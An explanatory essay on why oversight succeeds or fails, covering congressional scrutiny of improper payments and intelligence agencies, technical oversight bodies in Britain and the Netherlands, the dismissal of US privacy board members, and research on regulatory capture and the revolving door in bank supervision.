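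Ban and Hill used data from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had to testify about improper payments with agencies whose officials did not. After a hearing, the agency's rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.17 points when they looked at individual programmes. For one federal highway programme that spent $49 billion, a 0.2-point drop would save about $99 million and leave almost $600 million of improper payments. The average rate across audited programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

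The size of the effect is uncertain. Ban and Hill found a larger reduction, of 1.5 points, when they compared the average rate in all the years after a hearing with the rate before. A different method, designed to avoid a known bias in such comparisons, gave imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect. Committees may also have picked agencies that were about to improve anyway, though Ban and Hill found no sign of this in the rates before the hearings.

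Congress did not know how to fix improper payments, although they should have been an easy case for oversight. It agreed on the goal, passed five laws and received a figure for each major programme, so it could not blame a lack of will or basic facts, as legislatures usually can. At a hearing in 2016, the chair of a House subcommittee demanded that the health department come back with specific actions for reversing the trend, which meant asking the people under scrutiny to write the plan. The remedies were better computer systems, clearer paperwork and training for suppliers, which a committee cannot put in place itself.

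### Congress's own experts

Weber expected officials to resist a parliament that tried to inform itself, and Congress has gone further than most legislatures to do so. The Congressional Research Service, which began in 1914 as a unit of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports. Congress created the GAO in 1921 to audit federal spending, and the GAO later began to evaluate whether programmes worked. After the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, as Selin and Moore recount, legislators wanted information that did not come from the president. They founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise on scientific questions, and the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 to estimate what policies would cost. They had previously relied largely on the president's budget staff for such estimates.

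Congress's support agencies were largest between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The GAO then had about 5,000 staff, the Congressional Research Service more than 800, the Congressional Budget Office a little over 200 and the Office of Technology Assessment about 140. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save roughly $20 million a year and, by MacDonald's account, halved the staff of House committees. By 2015 the GAO had about 3,000 staff and the Research Service about 600, while the Budget Office had stayed about the same size. The GAO has since regained some staff, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that does part of the closed office's work.

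There is some evidence that this expertise affected what the government did. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Improper payments became a political issue partly because the GAO found $19.1 billion of them in nine sets of agency accounts for 1998. By the GAO's own count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, though this includes changes that agencies might have made anyway. Selin and Moore reviewed the wider research and found little evidence that congressional review makes agencies more responsive to what legislators want.

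The loss of staff in 1995 did not cause the whole decline in oversight, which in MacDonald's data begins in the late 1980s, when committees still had all their staff. Committees have also made less use of the experts they kept. The GAO sent the main House oversight committee an average of 271 documents a year around the turn of the century and 87 a year between 2019 and 2021. Selin and Moore suggest that legislators now have many other sources, and that neutral reports lack the political cues they look for. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by Elaine Kamarck, who finds that Congress is still willing to respond to alarms but less and less willing to patrol. She proposes a new office to give early warning of failures.

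In 2025 and 2026 the support agencies became part of the political conflict. The GAO found that the Trump administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold money Congress has voted to spend. A high-stakes controversy followed, according to the Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity*. House appropriators proposed in 2025 to cut the GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut. Congress's power to investigate has also become less secure. The Supreme Court has grown more willing to depart from its traditional deference to congressional inquiries, according to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators*.

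### Overseers who have to leave

McGrath's results suggest that experienced members oversee more, but they differ from new members in many other ways. Term limits in the US states offer a better test, because they remove experienced legislators whether or not they are good at the job. Voters in California, Colorado and Oklahoma approved the first modern limits in 1990, and other states followed. California's were among the strictest, allowing six years in the lower house and eight in the upper.

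Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, found that after term limits California's legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget and its oversight of the executive declined significantly. One likely reason is that legislators, like the officials Gailmard and Patty describe, learn the job only if they expect to stay. A legislator who will be gone in six years has little reason to spend two of them studying the prison system's finances, especially if an inquiry would finish after she has left.

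The California measure that imposed term limits also cut the legislature's spending by more than a third, and many expert staff left. Because the legislature lost experienced members and advisers at almost the same time, researchers cannot use California's record to separate the effects of the two losses.

### Parliaments in Europe

According to Brookings (2016), the framers of the US Constitution expected Congress to investigate the executive much as the British House of Commons investigated ministers. In modern Britain the governing party normally has a majority in the Commons, so if McGrath's pattern held, committees would rarely challenge the government. One British remedy is to have a member of the opposition chair the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. The committee works from reports by the National Audit Office, whose auditors have access to departments' records.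 The committee therefore has expert help and a chair with a motive to use it, even when one party controls both government and parliament.

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton (2011), in *Selective Influence*, tracked the recommendations of seven other Commons committees. Governments accepted about 40% of them and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded most often, but about a third of those calling for significant changes also succeeded. Ministers probably already intended to make some of the changes, so the committees' real influence may be smaller than these figures suggest. It may also be larger, if departments avoided decisions they would have had to defend in front of a committee.

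The European Parliament oversees the European Commission, which proposes and carries out most EU policy. EPRS (2016), the Parliament's research service, reports less tension between the two than between the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. The Parliament often uses oversight to suggest policy improvements, partly because the Commission holds most of the right to propose laws. The relationship was much less friendly in 1999. A Commission auditor had given members of the Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism, and the Parliament had a committee of five independent experts examine the allegations rather than trying to settle the facts itself. The entire Commission resigned within hours of the committee's report. The Parliament had long had the power to dismiss the Commission, but it needed an insider to report the wrongdoing and outside experts to confirm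 it.

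## Why has oversight of intelligence agencies so often failed?

The European Parliament had help from an insider and from outside experts when it brought down the Commission. Legislators who oversee spies can rarely count on either. People don't know when an intelligence agency has copied their phone records, so they don't complain. Even those who suspect surveillance may be unable to challenge it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers and journalists because they could not show that the government, which kept its targets secret, would monitor them.

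Secrecy also keeps out rival experts. A physicist without a security clearance cannot examine a spy satellite. The companies that build the satellites understand them, but they profit from selling more. Members of Congress can't easily ask their own advisers either. The political scientist Amy Zegart reports in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that few of the members' personal staff have clearances, and that members must read classified documents in a secure room. One intelligence committee aide guessed that fewer than half of the members read them.

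That leaves insiders, who can complain to the intelligence community's inspector general, as one did about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, or go to the press and risk prison.

### The American system since the 1970s

For almost thirty years after the CIA's creation in 1947, Congress left oversight of the agency to subcommittees of its armed services committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) calls this oversight "nominal" and says Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. In 1974 journalists reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States, and the next year the House and Senate each began an investigation. The Senate's investigators, led by Frank Church, found that American companies had for decades given copies of international telegrams to the National Security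 Agency, which intercepts communications. They also found that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups.

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House in 1977. By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and report illegal activities and significant failures to them. But the president may limit disclosure of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

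In 1978 Congress also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The chief justice picks its members from ordinary federal judges. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's lawyers. Between 1979 and 2012 the court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications. Refusals alone may understate its scrutiny, since the court told Congress that over three months in 2013 it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. Neither figure is much evidence of whether the applications were accurate.

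The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the newest of these bodies. The 9/11 Commission proposed it, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Its members can read classified files and publish recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to change anything.

### Why legislators don't learn the subject

The same commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004. Most explanations at the time blamed the Bush administration for withholding information. Zegart thought Congress was also to blame, and supported this with interviews and with records of what committees did.

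In a comparison of fifteen congressional committees in five separate years between 1985 and 2005, the intelligence committees held the fewest hearings in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, a third or more of armed services committee members have typically had military experience.

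Members of the intelligence committees could learn on the job, but term limits forced them to leave. Since 1977, the House has limited service on its committee to four two-year terms. The Senate had an eight-year limit until October 2004. That month Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of a member's time on it. Zegart's figures for 1975 to 2008 show how much less experienced these committees were than others.

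| Committee | Senators who served ten years or more | Representatives who served ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

Defenders of term limits on the intelligence committees argue that the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart replies that Congress has never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, which face the same danger. She thinks members like the limits because they want to leave the committees. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers vote, organise and supply free information. No state depends on intelligence in the same way, and members who work hard on it cannot tell voters what they did.

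The intelligence committees also lack control over money. They approve programmes, but separate appropriations committees decide how much to spend on them. An agency that dislikes an intelligence committee's decision can quietly ask the appropriators to reverse it. The Senate subcommittee responsible for this spending also handled the whole defence budget, about $636 billion in 2010, with seven professional staff. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller revealed that the intelligence committee had voted twice to cancel a secret satellite programme, and that the appropriators had overruled it. *The New York Times* reported that the cost had almost doubled, to $9.5 billion, and that the satellite could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The Senate has voted once since 2001 on giving the intelligence committee power over spending, and rejected it by 73 to 24. Only one member of the Appropriations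 Committee voted in favour.

Counts of hearings, including Zegart's, miss the work that committees do outside them. Her explanation also fits poorly with the Senate's decision in 2004 to abolish the term limit for its intelligence committee, since by her account the limit suited senators. It better explains why Congress's handling of intelligence budgets changed little even after the attacks of September 2001.

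She also argues that oversight would probably improve little even if the agencies fully briefed Congress, because legislators would not know what to ask. That is plausible if only Congress hears the briefings. If the public heard them too, campaign groups, companies and academics could suggest questions, as they do for other committees.

### The Iraq weapons estimate

In September 2002, President Bush was seeking authority to go to war with Iraq. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee learned that the agencies had not written a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their formal joint judgement, about Iraq's weapons. The Democrats demanded one, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks, delivering it on 1 October, ten days before Congress authorised war.

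The estimate given to legislators said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it included dissents. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had ordered were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence of a revived nuclear programme compelling. A shorter public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but didn't identify them, and it dropped many of the other caveats.

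Every member of Congress could read the classified version of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. A legislator did not need to know physics to notice that the Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge experts, disagreed with the CIA, or to ask those experts to testify. On the nuclear question, Congress failed mainly through lack of will, though the rush to a vote also contributed.

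Reading the intelligence estimate more carefully would have helped legislators less on biological weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. CIA officers had never interviewed him, and some doubted him. The estimate recorded no dissent on this point, so legislators could not learn from it about the doubts that would have made them suspicious. An experienced overseer might still have asked how many sources there were and who had met them.

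The analysts mostly believed what they wrote, so they were not simply misleading their overseers. After the invasion of Iraq, the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent about a year reviewing the intelligence behind the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In July 2004 the committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported. Congressional staff could therefore assess the evidence once they had the files and enough time, but the committee reported its findings sixteen months after the war began.

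### The phone records

From 2006 the surveillance court ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of most calls in the United States. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government argued that all the call records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find a suspect's contacts. Most Americans learned of this in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

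The judges did know about the programme, and they had allowed analysts to search the records only for phone numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that an automatic alert system had been comparing incoming records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The NSA had described the list inaccurately to the court for more than two years. It explained that no single person at the agency had fully understood how the system worked.

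Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He later told *The Washington Post* that the court had to rely on the government to report its own breaches because it could not investigate them. The judges had the legal power to ask for a demonstration or appoint an independent engineer, but the court had no technical staff and no opposing lawyer to suggest either. They failed mainly because they lacked knowledge, some of which the agency also lacked in this case.

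The congressional intelligence committees received briefings on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and most of their members supported it. Before Congress renewed the law behind the programme in 2011, the administration supplied a classified description for all members to read, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member who objected to the programme, could only hint at its existence in public. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew that this was false but did not contradict him. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but the Senate can still punish a member who reveals secrets.

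After the leak, officials defended the phone records programme by claiming that NSA surveillance had helped to stop 54 terrorist plots. The privacy board reviewed the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) credits the board with helping Congress decide in 2015 to leave the records with the phone companies.

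The intelligence committees could have made the same check years earlier. Their members had access, and the check didn't need many people, since a five-person board with a small staff later did it. The committees probably lacked the will. Most other representatives did not have access.

### The CIA's interrogations

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation, which included waterboarding and keeping prisoners awake for up to a week. The agency first told the intelligence committees' leaders about these methods in September 2002, after it had already used them. It did not brief most other committee members until the day in September 2006 when President Bush announced the programme to the public. The CIA told its overseers that the methods had produced life-saving intelligence that it could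 not have obtained otherwise.

The committees' leaders had some reason for doubt. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general criticised the programme and found no evidence that the plots it uncovered were imminent. The following year Rockefeller, by then the Senate committee's senior Democrat, asked for more than a hundred documents cited in the inspector general's report and called for an investigation, but the committee's Republican majority did not open one. That November CIA officers destroyed videotapes of interrogations, which would have been the best evidence of what had happened.

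News of the destroyed tapes led the committee to begin a study in 2009. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and examined the twenty successes that the agency cited most often. For each, they checked when the CIA had first learned the important facts, and from whom. In some cases the information came from another source, or from the prisoner before the harsh treatment began. The study concluded that the CIA's accounts of all twenty were wrong in fundamental respects.

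The CIA disputed many of these conclusions and maintained that the interrogations had yielded useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee also dissented. Critics pointed out that the staff had not interviewed any of the officers involved, some of whom were then under criminal investigation. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched computer files belonging to the Senate staff, and the agency's director apologised. The committee published a 500-page summary that December, almost six years after President Obama had ended the programme.

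Until 2006, oversight failed mainly for lack of access, because most members did not know there was anything to examine. The 2005 decision not to investigate was a failure of will. Lack of expertise mattered less than one might expect, because comparing the date on a cable with the date of an interrogation takes no special training, though judging an interrogation technique may.

### Overseers with technical staff

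Engineers would have been most useful to the surveillance court. In 2015 Congress let the court appoint outside advisers on law and technology, but it still relies mainly on judges and lawyers. Britain and the Netherlands have given technical specialists a more regular role in oversight.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, led by a senior judge, began work in 2017 and replaced three older bodies. One of its judicial commissioners must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept messages or hack a device before the warrant takes effect. Its inspectors visit the agencies and examine their records, and a panel of scientists and engineers advises it on technology. Unlike an American surveillance judge in 2009, a British commissioner who doubts an agency's description of a computer system can send someone to look at it.

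In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that one of its computer systems held intercepted data without proper controls on who could copy it or when staff had to delete it. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law from 2014 onwards. Inspectors had visited MI5 throughout that time without discovering the problem. Once they knew about it, they could inspect the system, and the commissioner made further warrants depend on improvements. The inspectors' technical staff were more useful for checking those improvements than they had been for finding the fault.

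The Dutch divide oversight between two bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) must approve a minister's permission for hacking, interception and other intrusive methods. Two of its three members have been judges, and the third is a technical expert. The older Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) investigates what the agencies do afterwards.

In this system an engineer votes on each operation instead of only advising a judge. The agencies complained that the approvals were too slow and rigid for operations against foreign hackers, who change servers quickly. The government proposed a temporary law that moved part of the checking from before an operation to during it. Bert Hubert, a software developer and then the TIB's technical member, resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would leave little use for his expertise. The law, which took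 effect in 2024, also gave the CTIVD power to stop some operations and let the agencies appeal to a higher court.

Nobody can say with confidence that these bodies do better than the American ones, because the breaches that inspectors miss seldom become public. They also have a narrower job, which is mostly to check whether an agency obeyed the law. A British commissioner or a Dutch engineer would not have had to decide whether Iraq's tubes were for rockets.

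### The privacy board's empty seats

The US privacy board was the closest American counterpart, but it could only advise. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct formal business. Members serve six-year terms and may stay up to a year longer, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). One member, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist from Princeton.

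In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Felten and the board's other two Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin and Travis LeBlanc, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reported. One Republican seat was already vacant, which left Beth Williams as the only member. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press in *Watching the Watchers* that the board had studied facial recognition at airports for several years but could not publish its report without a quorum. The board had also shrunk to one member in 2017, so a president can stop its work by leaving seats empty.

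The staff continued to write reports, and in April 2026 they published one that largely praised Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies and that was due to lapse that month. Civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In 2023 the board had split three to two over how far to restrict the programme, with Williams in the minority, and by the time of the 2026 report all three members of the majority were gone. The staff may still have been right about the law's value.

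Felten and LeBlanc sued in February 2025. The law that set up the board does not expressly stop a president from removing its members, but in May Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009, ruled that the board's independent design implied such protection. He ordered the government to reinstate Felten and LeBlanc. Without that protection, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

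The federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order on 1 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges reasoned that the president may remove such officials at will unless a statute clearly limits removal, and that the board's statute did not. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, which weakened the two men's case.

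The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when Hannah James, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, according to Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026), an appeals panel considered the removal of members from two "obscure government boards". One of them was probably the privacy board. Felten's term, including the extra year, ended in January 2026, while LeBlanc's lasts until January 2028. Even if LeBlanc won and rejoined Williams, the board would be one member short of a quorum.

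## How do regulated experts come to shape their regulators' judgement?

Intelligence agencies can withhold what their overseers need to know, but a bank regulator can usually demand any file. The people the bank sends to explain the file often earn more than the regulator's staff and know the subject better. Much of what the regulator learns about the bank therefore comes from the bank, which would like less regulation.

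Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steadily shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Officials may go along because they gain something, or because the industry knows more than they do and has persuaded them.

### Capture through interests

The best-known account is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry usually "acquires" its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. An industry can use the government's power to compel people, which companies lack, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers to entry than cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new competitors who would take a share of them.

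In return, the industry offers political parties votes and money. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that finding out about it isn't worth the trouble. US limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year by Stigler's figures, and he was sure informed voters would have rejected them.

Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. The data fitted both predictions. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road safety does not obviously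 explain the difference. His results on the licensing of occupations, such as barbers and dentists, were much weaker.

In this account, voters are ignorant but regulators know what they are doing. Stigler compared economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways to people who criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. If he was right, better training for the commissioners would have changed nothing, because they did not want to act differently.

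### Capture through knowledge

A regulator who wants to make the right decision can still end up serving the industry. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model how this could happen in banking. The title phrase comes from the economist Martin Hellwig.

In the model a bank is either strong or weak, and only the bank knows which. Strict rules are costly, so the regulator wants to impose them only on weak banks. Without more information, though, it would impose them on every bank. A bank can try to avoid the rules by presenting an argument, such as a study or a stress test. Hakenes and Schnabel compare this to drawing balls from an urn, where a green ball is evidence against strict rules and a red ball is evidence for them. In their numerical example, 80% of a strong bank's balls are green, compared with 20% of a weak bank's.

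The bank pays for each draw, throws back the red balls and shows the regulator a green one. Even this hand-picked evidence is informative, because weak banks must search for longer, so more of them decide the search isn't worth the money.

Arguments also differ in complexity. Some regulators can follow all of them, while others can follow only the simpler ones and understand less than the bank does. A bank that draws a complicated red ball can therefore present it anyway and hope that the regulator cannot tell its colour.

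A regulator in that position could admit to not understanding the argument. But a fully competent regulator would have either accepted or refuted it, so the admission would reveal a lack of competence and damage the regulator's career. Approving the bank is safer for the regulator. The mistake may come to light if the bank gets into trouble, but strong banks sometimes get into trouble too, so nobody can be sure that the regulator didn't understand the argument.

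A simplified example, not taken from Hakenes and Schnabel, shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 80 of 100 strong banks and 30 of 100 weak ones have valid arguments. The rest submit nonsense, which the regulator fails to see through half the time. The last row of the table also assumes that half of the valid arguments are too complicated for the regulator to follow.

| What the regulator does | Strong banks approved | Weak banks approved | Weak banks' share of approvals |
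|---|---|---|---|
| Understands every argument | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| Approves what it cannot follow | 90 | 65 | 42% |
| Approves every bank | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Refuses what it cannot follow | 40 | 15 | 27% |

A regulator who bluffs approves 45 more banks than a fully competent one, and 35 of those 45 are weak. A regulator who refuses whatever they cannot follow keeps the weak banks' share at 27%, but rejects half of the strong banks that had a good case.

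In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, even that drawback can disappear, because banks look for simpler arguments if the regulator announces that it will accept only those it understands. The regulator can keep the range of acceptable arguments narrow, so that they remain hard to find and therefore informative. If it understands enough to do this, it decides as well as a fully competent regulator. So the harm in this model comes from hiding ignorance, and an ignorant regulator with no career to protect could still decide well.

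Hakenes and Schnabel apply the model to the rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules let large banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed. Some ended up with capital as low as 2% of their assets. The models were also harder for regulators to check than the earlier fixed ratios. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest returning to simpler rules, paying regulators enough to compete for experts, or protecting regulators from career pressure. If none of that is possible, a simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets could back up the complicated rules. Such a ratio ignores how risky the assets are, which is why regulators moved to complicated rules.

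Hakenes and Schnabel's model fits this history, but they do not test it, and regulators may have approved the banks' models because they believed in them. A Hoover Institution summary of a talk by the economist Amit Seru describes a similar error. Before the crisis, regulators used statistical models of loan defaults that dated from a time when lenders kept the loans they made. Once lenders began selling their loans, the models underestimated the risk, and even a regulator who understood every equation could have missed this.

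Regulators may also rely on the industry for information because doing so is cheaper than investigating. *A Theory of Soft Capture* models a regulator who must tell a politician what type of firm it is dealing with. The regulator's own investigation would be more accurate but costs money, while the firm offers a less accurate account for free. The regulator passes on the firm's account to save money, without any bribe or promise of a job. Some regulators go further and leave inspections to the firm or its contractors.

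These theories imply different remedies. Training would help a regulator who is pretending to understand the firm's account, but it would do little for one who understands the account and finds it convenient.

### When regulators and bankers swap jobs

People who move between regulators and industry may bring knowledge and loyalties from one to the other. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to be lenient with it. A banker who becomes a supervisor may know where banks hide their problems but still judge those problems as a banker would.

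Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking site for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. Regulators moved to or from the private sector less than half as often as private-sector workers changed jobs. But agencies had trouble keeping educated staff. The median stay was six years, and people with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree left about two years sooner than others. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

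Lucca and colleagues compared these moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. When enforcement was intense, slightly more regulators left for the private sector, and many more people joined the agencies. If regulators were going easy on banks in exchange for jobs, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. Lucca and colleagues think this pattern fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. Regulators would then have a reason to make the rules too complicated, rather than too lax.

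More complicated rules would give banks more opportunities to confuse Hakenes and Schnabel's regulator, but the evidence for schooling is thin. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve", and enforcement actions measure how strict regulators are, not how complicated the rules are. Banks in trouble may also hire former regulators because they need help complying with orders. Totals also cannot show whether a particular examiner did a favour for a particular bank.

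There is better evidence that regulators care about future jobs. US federal employees whose base salary is above a threshold face restrictions on what they can do after leaving government. Using payroll data on 22 million employees, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a significant cluster of salaries just below the threshold. Some employees apparently accept lower pay to avoid the restrictions. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. But the estimated effect on leniency is small. Removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, according to Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*.

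### Two examiners, one bank

It is hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or just supervises good banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by studying a US policy under which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines which examiner comes, a bank can't choose the more lenient one. Both examiners rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

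Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into severe difficulty later, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings went with a 40% higher chance of this. State leniency may have delayed banks in fixing their problems, although the study cannot prove that it caused the later difficulty.

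Agarwal and colleagues considered three reasons for the leniency and found that concern for the local economy had the largest effect. State examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was high, presumably because they didn't want to threaten jobs or lending.

Lack of expertise also seemed to matter. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made a clear difference. These results are roughly what one would expect if some examiners were approving things they did not understand, though nobody observed them doing so.

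The third possible reason was corruption, including the hope of a job in finance. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for it in the 2013 version of their paper, although they had named capture by industry as a partial explanation in their 2012 draft. States where more examiners later found jobs in finance were stricter. They interpret this both as a sign that those examiners were more able and as evidence against the revolving door. One figure cannot settle both questions, because able examiners might still do occasional favours for a future employer.

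### Bankers who become supervisors

Much less research covers moves in the other direction, from industry to regulator. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) traced the careers of 185 executives at 13 national supervisors in ten European countries between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40% had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there. Executives' backgrounds differed a lot between countries. At the Bank of Italy, all but one of the executives had been managers there before joining its board.

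Investors mostly did not react when a supervisor appointed someone from finance. The exception was 19 appointments of people who had worked for a listed bank that the supervisor oversaw. Shares in those banks rose about 0.8% more than otherwise expected over two days, but the gain soon disappeared. Shares in competing banks fell. Colonnello and colleagues suspect that investors expected the appointee to favour a former employer, because a more competent supervisor would not obviously help one bank at its rivals' expense.

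Share prices reflect only what investors expected. Colonnello and colleagues also examined banks' behaviour and found no robust link between the proportion of former financiers on a supervisor's board and banks' capital or growth. They found weak evidence that banks held less capital when more of their supervisors had been managers in finance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and the effects of former bankers' expertise and loyalties may cancel out.

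Investors also like moves from regulators to financial firms. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced hiring a former US regulator. The firms may have wanted knowledge of the rules, friends at the agency, or both. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits on such moves should depend on the agency people leave and the job they take. That seems sensible, since a general ban would also keep out some of the expertise agencies lack.

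### How to prove capture

After a disaster, commentators often blame capture because the regulator had friends in the industry or because some company benefited from the rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think commentators reach this diagnosis far too easily. They trace part of the problem to Stigler's view that a regulation's purpose should be inferred from its effects. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. The economist Sam Peltzman, a more cautious follower of Stigler, gives drug-safety tests and the banking reforms of 2010 as examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large companies could afford both more easily than small ones could, but the rules may still have been good for the public.

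Carpenter and Moss would require a critic to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in a form that others could prove wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares for US airlines from 1938, is a popular example of capture. Stigler pointed out that the Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation. The harm is fairly easy to show, because flights within California, which the Board did not regulate, were much cheaper than similar flights between states.

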